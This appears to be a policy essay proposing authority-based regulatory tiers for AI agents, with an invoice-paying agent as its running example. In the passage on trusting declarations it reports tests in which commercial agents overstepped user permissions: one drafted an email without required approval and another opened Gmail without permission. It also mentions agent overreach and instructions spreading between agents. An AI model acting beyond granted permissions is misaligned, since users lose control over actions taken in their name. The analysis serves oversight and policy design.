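Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI recommends limiting agents' autonomy and access. The invoice agent's caps are one such limit, and a company following the framework might also remove the agent's access to any accounts it didn't need.

This advice is meant to reduce agents' authority, whereas regulatory tiers would allow some agents to have a lot of it but require more from their deployers. The two approaches could work together, because a deployer that wanted to stay in a low tier would have a reason to follow the advice.

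### Trigger, duty or absent

| Rules | What decides who has duties | Role of authority |
|---|---|---|
| China's Implementation Opinions | Field of use and potential impact | Duty: agents must stay within what the user authorised |
| Shanghai's trial rule | Use in supervising government purchasing | Duty: the agent may not make the official decision |
| British licensing | Kind of financial activity | Trigger in part: a new function can require a licence |
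| FCA guidance for licensed firms | Having a licence | Duty: firms must understand their systems' autonomy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed use | Trigger in part, through the exception for minor influence; otherwise a duty of proportionate oversight |
| Singapore's framework | Nothing, since it is voluntary | Advice to limit autonomy and access |
| American model-risk guidance | A model's exposure and purpose | Absent, because the guidance excludes agents |

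China's entry describes a policy that other rules would have to put into effect, so its duty is weaker than the European one will be.

The two partial triggers both depend on what kind of thing an agent does, such as moving customers' money or influencing a hiring decision, and not on how much it may do. India's payment network comes closer to a trigger based on the size of the grant, because it sets a much lower spending limit for a delegate who can pay without approval. But those limits restrict the authority itself and don't impose heavier duties on a deployer with a larger grant.

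Under almost all of these rules, therefore, raising the invoice agent's cap to €200,000 would not change the company's duties. The most likely exception is China, if regulators there decided to count spending limits as part of an agent's potential impact. They would then need a way to find out the limits. A regulator can usually learn an agent's field or activity from how its provider describes and sells it, but the cap is in the company's own payment settings.

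## What an enforceable authority tier would need

A law that tied duties to an agent's authority would depend on information that only the deployer has, and the deployer can change that authority in a minute. Legislators would have to decide who reports an agent's authority, what they report and when, and how to deal with firms that deliberately keep their agents' authority just under a threshold.

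### Who reports

The deployer knows the permissions and the developer knows the model, but a vendor between them may also adapt the model for a particular job. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, write that nobody in this supply chain has complete information. The business that uses the resulting system may never hear about weaknesses that others found earlier, probably because suppliers keep them confidential.

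The deployer should probably declare the agent's permissions and limits, and the vendor and developer should supply a standard statement of the product's default permissions, how it enforces them and how it is known to fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that deployers in the EU are already bound by what their agents do within the scope they configured, and advises them to record that scope. The law itself would need to require the statement from the vendor and developer, because lawsuits may not give developers enough reason to supply it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

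Reporting duties can also discourage firms from monitoring their AI. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself, while a firm that barely monitors it can plausibly say it didn't know. A legislator could respond by putting any agent whose authority the deployer can't account for in the top tier. This would be harsh on a small firm that bought a badly documented product, but it would give the firm a reason to buy a better documented one.

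Consumers also deploy agents. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor who asked his assistant, Instinct, to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. A sensible law would not have required him to file a declaration before using the assistant.

A law also should not rely much on rules that consumers write themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared policies written in advance with case-by-case approval and an automatic mode, using 113 participants who had no professional software background. The policies they wrote led to fewer prompts than case-by-case approval but blocked less overreach than either alternative.

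The company that sells a consumer assistant should therefore report on its customers' behalf, stating the default authority and the most that a customer can grant. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer has no seller to report for them. A bank can still cap what such an agent spends, but only if it can tell that the customer is using one. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank wouldn't admit unvetted outside agents, and that the broker Schwab was blocking unauthorised ones.

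### Granted or effective authority

Many programs hold more access than they use. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 ordinary apps that connect to Google accounts. One was Canvas, which students use to submit assignments. It requests full access to a student's Google Drive, but only reads files so that the student can choose one. An agent with the same access could delete everything in the Drive.

The same excess occurs with agents. *SkillScope* (2026) found thousands of published add-on skills for agents that take actions beyond what their task needs. Access also tends to grow. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the tools that agents use, developers request more permissions when they add features but don't give any up when they remove features. An attacker who takes control of an agent gets the combined access of all its tools.

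The tier should therefore depend on effective authority whenever it exceeds what the deployer granted. The deployer would declare what it meant to allow and list every credential the agent can reach. But a deployer that searches thoroughly will find more stray passwords than a careless one, and could end up in a higher tier as a result. A grace period would help by excluding access that the deployer finds and removes within, say, 30 days.

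The declaration should list facts instead of giving a score, partly because permissions can't always be ranked. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) used published tables from Google and Microsoft that show which permissions allow which operations. Google's tables cover 517 programming interfaces and often list several permissions for an operation, any one of which is enough. Sometimes two permissions are both as narrow as possible for a task, but each allows operations the other doesn't. In one such case, Microsoft's privilege scale gives both the same value. A deployer told to grant the least access possible could then correctly choose either permission, and a regulator couldn't say which granted less access.

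The invoice agent's declaration could be short:

- It pays approved suppliers from one account, up to €2,000 per payment and €20,000 in any 24 hours.
- It reads invoices and the ledger.
- It can't change supplier records or its own limits, or create other agents.
- The bank enforces both payment limits.
- A clerk reconciles the payments every five days.

A regulator could work out from this that the company has up to €100,000 at risk.

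### How far to trust a declaration

A declaration of an agent's authority limits the agent only as far as software enforces it. Michael and Roesner survey 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let users set an agent's permissions. They identify three common aims: requiring little work from the user, stating the rules precisely enough for mathematical analysis, and enforcing them deterministically. Deterministic enforcement means that ordinary software or the user, rather than another language model, decides whether an action breaks a rule.

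Twelve of the systems are designed for the first aim, eleven for the second and twelve for the third, but none fully achieves all three. None comes with a proof that its enforcement software works as designed, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. A company could use one of these systems to write an exact declaration without knowing whether the software would enforce it.

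Michael and Roesner's tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026 give more cause for doubt. The Claude chatbot lets users always allow an action, block it or require approval. With approval required, Claude still created an email draft without asking, apparently because a language model had approved the action in the user's place. The user could prevent this only by cutting off the tool altogether. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users couldn't revoke access to a folder, and reopening an old session restored that access. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail through its remote browser, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so elsewhere.

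The companies may have changed these products since, and the survey covers settings for individual users, not the central controls a large employer might have. But a deployer who declared in June that a person approved every action could have been wrong without knowing it.

A regulator should therefore give credit only for limits that software outside the agent enforces and somebody has tested. This is practical for payments, because a bank can refuse them. It is harder for email and documents, so many office agents would count as having wider authority than their deployers intended. Tool descriptions are another weak point. Many agents connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's description covers everything it does.

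### A ceiling or a log

An agent's permissions can change several times a day, and no regulator could move it between tiers that often. Basing the tier on a declared ceiling, like the one in Shajari's system, avoids this. The company could cut the invoice agent's daily limit to €5,000 for a week without telling anyone, but it would have to notify the regulator before raising the limit above €20,000.

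The alternative, logging everything continuously, would record every change, but a log of payments would show only how much authority the agent used, such as €300 on a quiet night, and not how much it had. Logs also help only if somebody reads them. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to discover, and a security control detected only 11 of the 59.

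Many companies couldn't produce a useful log anyway. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. The invoice agent would need its own account, because if it logged in with the finance manager's password, its payments would look like the manager's in the log.

The two methods work best together. The ceiling would set the tier, and a log of permission changes and refused actions would show whether the ceiling had held. This log would be much smaller than a record of everything the agent did. The law could also base the tier on the highest ceiling of the past year, so that a company couldn't get a lower tier by reducing its limits just for an inspection. A shop that needed a higher limit only in December would then have the extra duties until the following December.

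### Registers, identifiers and audits

An identifier is a code that shows which agent took an action, and a register links the code to somebody responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for two levels of registration. Basic registration would give the agent a unique code. Standard registration would also record its function, its deployer, the data it may access and its autonomy class, and would give the deployer some legal protection in return. Standard registration is close to a register of authority, although it doesn't list spending limits.

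The EU's register of high-risk systems is further from one. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that nothing links a system's behaviour to its entry, and that the register leaves out agents without a listed use, which are probably the majority. The invoice agent has no listed use, so the register would leave it out.

China has gone furthest with identifiers. In June, Cao (2026) reported on the new national system in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*. Wang and Xia (2026), in *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, report that organisers of a July meeting issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries. The standards behind the codes are guidance. Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026) reports that in September Xiamen became the second city, after Beijing, to open a trial centre that registers agents and verifies their identities. The United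 States is at an earlier stage. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme in February that includes a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation.

A register doesn't have to be public. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that splits the link between an agent and its owner across two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is, and the State Information Center knows which pseudonym the agent belongs to. An investigator has to compel both agencies in order to identify an agent's owner. Some of the paper's authors work for bodies that run the system, and the paper was written before the system launched, so it has no results from use. The authors acknowledge that a "straw principal", a real person who isn't the one actually responsible,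 could still stand behind an agent.

Registration alone doesn't establish that an entry is true, so someone has to check. For the invoice agent, an auditor could:

- attempt a payment of €2,001, and an eleventh payment of €2,000 within 24 hours
- try every credential the agent can reach and compare what it opens with the declaration
- compare the bank's records with the agent's log
- look for increases in the limits that nobody reported
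- cancel the agent's credentials and see whether queued payments stop too.

An auditor would run the riskier tests in a copy of the payment system, whose settings might differ from the real one's. Poor records would be a more common obstacle. When Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis with senior executives, the mock company's audit trails lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent had done.

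### Staying under a threshold

If duties begin at €50,000 a day, a company that wants to spend €200,000 could avoid them by using five agents with €40,000 each. To prevent this, the regulator would add up the authority of every agent that one deployer controls, including sub-agents and its subsidiaries' agents. Banks already apply this rule, aggregation under common control, to connected borrowers. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that use their parent's tool server inherit its registration, which would make some of the aggregation easier.

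Aggregation fails if a deployer hides its control behind a straw principal. It can also overstate authority. A retailer with 5,000 agents that may each spend €20 has €100,000 of authority in total, but it is spread over largely unrelated purchases. In such cases, a shared limit would be a fairer measure. If all 5,000 agents draw on an account that pays out no more than €10,000 a day, their total is €10,000.

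A company could also stay in a low tier by keeping a nominal human approver. It could have a clerk click "approve" on each payment and declare that the agent can't pay anyone alone. Even an honest reviewer may stop reading the requests, a problem described as "approval fatigue" in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A rule to address this would count an approval only if the reviewer catches a set share of planted errors. But Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, so a high pass mark would disqualify most approvers, while a low one would let a company into a lower tier based on a check that usually fails.

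The hardest case is authority that moves into ordinary software. Suppose the company withdraws the invoice agent's permission to pay and has it write a list of payments instead. A simple script then automatically pays everything on the list. The agent only writes a file and the script isn't AI, but the same payments go out. To prevent this, the law would have to attribute to the agent whatever follows automatically from its output.

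That rule needs a stopping point. If the script checks each item against a purchase order and an approved supplier list, it limits the agent's authority, and the law should encourage such checks. A reasonable test is to ask which payments the script would refuse. If it would pay any amount to anyone on the list, the agent has unlimited authority over the account. If it rejects everything above €2,000, the agent has a €2,000 cap. The test is harder to apply when an agent only influences a later decision, for example by producing a sales forecast that another program uses to order stock.

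### Ten million small agents

Adding up agents' authority by deployer misses the combined authority of agents that belong to different people. Suppose ten million households each have a shopping agent with a €100 limit. Any sensible law would put each agent in the lowest tier, but together they could spend €1 billion.

The total matters little if the agents fail independently. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of wasting its €100 on a given day, about 1,000 will do so each day, and the combined loss will rarely differ from €100,000 by more than €10,000. If they all use the same model, and on one day in 10,000 a fault makes every one of them waste its money, the average daily loss is still €100,000, but it comes as a single loss of €1 billion. A regulator could not distinguish these situations by inspecting one household's agent.

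Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for agents that are partly alike. Take the part of each agent's behaviour that doesn't respond to the true state of affairs. Its average across N agents has this variance:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. With ten million agents the first term practically disappears, but the second, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, doesn't depend on the number of agents.

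To estimate the floor, they gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that reacted to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model and couldn't fall below 0.010 however many models were used, so adding models could remove only about half of it. The correlation between two models rose with their capability, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. The result on providers is tentative because there were only seven models, but it suggests that buying from several companies may protect against shared misjudgement less than hoped.

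Similar behaviour among agents isn't always harmful. In simulated markets, agents that agreed with one another moved prices closer to true value. But when every agent read the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The simulations covered only trading, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other agents, such as shopping agents, would behave the same way.

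Trout and colleagues give some reasons for optimism. Model providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Security researchers have found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale. A backup helps when a provider goes offline, but not when the model keeps running and makes the same mistake everywhere. It also wouldn't stop a malicious instruction from spreading between agents, which has so far happened only in researchers' demonstrations.

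### Whether developers should count the total

A developer that sells its own shopping agent can multiply the number of customers by each customer's limit, and the law should require it to report the result. A developer that rents out a model generally can't do this, because it doesn't see the permissions that customers attach to the model. The regulator would have to ask for the model's name in every declaration and add up the limits for each model. Trout and colleagues note that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of agents depends on the same three model providers, or on the same tools and data.

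The total would be rough. Agents in the lowest tier don't file declarations, so the total would miss many of the small agents it is meant to include unless their sellers reported them. If two agents draw on one account, the total would count that account twice. For a model anyone can download, there might be no company that could fix a fault in every copy. A total of €1 billion in authority is the most that could go wrong at once, rather than a forecast of what will.

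Still, a large total would justify duties that would make no sense for a single household. The developer might have to test each update on a small share of agents first, and be able to halt them all. Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate whole groups of agents, much as exchanges suspend trading. Reed and colleagues report that a British parliamentary committee has recommended stress tests for AI in finance by the end of 2026. They also expect Britain to designate major AI providers as critical third parties, which would bring them partly under financial regulation.

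Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove the shared part of the risk when the harm is irreversible. In their model, only preventing the harmful action or reducing dependence on one model lowers it. They also show that a shared model can attract attackers, because the gain from an attack may grow with the number of agents while its cost stays the same. For shopping agents, prevention could be as simple as holding each payment to a new seller for a day. A fault affecting all ten million agents could then cost far less than €1 billion.

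### An illustrative table

The table below is the author's illustration, not a published proposal or any country's law. It sets the model's capability against the agent's authority. "At risk" is the most the agent could lose before somebody checks its work.

| Agent's authority | Less capable model | More capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Produces drafts that a person reads | Tier 1 | Tier 1 (memo agent) |
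| Narrow permissions enforced by outside software, up to €50,000 at risk | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Narrow permissions enforced by outside software, with more than €50,000 at risk or access to sensitive records | Tier 3 | Tier 3 (invoice agent) |
| Open-ended permissions, or limits that exist only as instructions | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |

In Tier 1, the deployer would only keep its own record of the agent's permissions. Tier 2 would add a registered ceiling on those permissions and a log of changes. Tier 3 would add a yearly test of the limits by an outside party. Tier 4 would require an audit before the agent starts work, including the developer's test results for the model.

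Capability changes the tier only in the last row, because only open-ended permissions let a more capable model do more. The table assumes that both agents in the running example use the same leading model.

The invoice agent is in Tier 3 because it could pay out €100,000 before the clerk reconciles the accounts. Daily reconciliation would reduce that amount to €20,000 and move the agent to Tier 2, so the company could avoid the yearly test. If the company then raised the daily limit to €200,000, the agent would return to Tier 3.

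The memo agent's tier depends on what it can access. If a password for the payment service is in a shared folder the agent can open, only instructions keep the agent from using it, so its effective authority would put it in Tier 4. That seems severe for an agent that writes memos, but the company could fix it in minutes by moving the password where the agent can't access it.

No evidence supports the €50,000 boundary, and a regulator would need loss data to choose a better one. Someone would also have to define what counts as "more capable". The table also treats one medical record and a million as equally sensitive.

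### What it would cost

*The Integrator Advantage* presents 14 controls as the minimum for small and medium-sized companies that use agents, including a register of agents, a permission model, an audit trail and a kill switch. That is a lot of work for a company with five employees that wants an agent to pay some invoices. Sellers could reduce the work by filling in most of the declaration automatically from the product's settings. But customers would probably sign it without reading it, and an error in the seller's form would then appear in every customer's declaration.

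Permission records are also sensitive. The invoice agent's declaration would reveal how the company pays its suppliers, and the declaration for a consumer's assistant could reveal which clinic or lender it deals with. A central register of which agents can move the most money would be useful to thieves. The regulator could hold only each agent's code, deployer and tier, and leave the details with the deployer until an audit, but it would then have less data for adding up authority across agents.

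According to He and colleagues, a signed record of every call makes it easier to trace harm to an agent, but it also lets a service link all of that agent's calls over time. Their design, split between two agencies, hides the owner's name from businesses but not from a state that can compel both agencies to disclose what they hold.

Thresholds in euros would go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. At 2% inflation, €50,000 loses about 18% of its value in ten years, while the computation needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold each year. The legislator could index the amount to prices. The line between less and more capable models would need revising much more often, perhaps every year, and each revision could move agents into Tier 4 even if their deployers had changed nothing.
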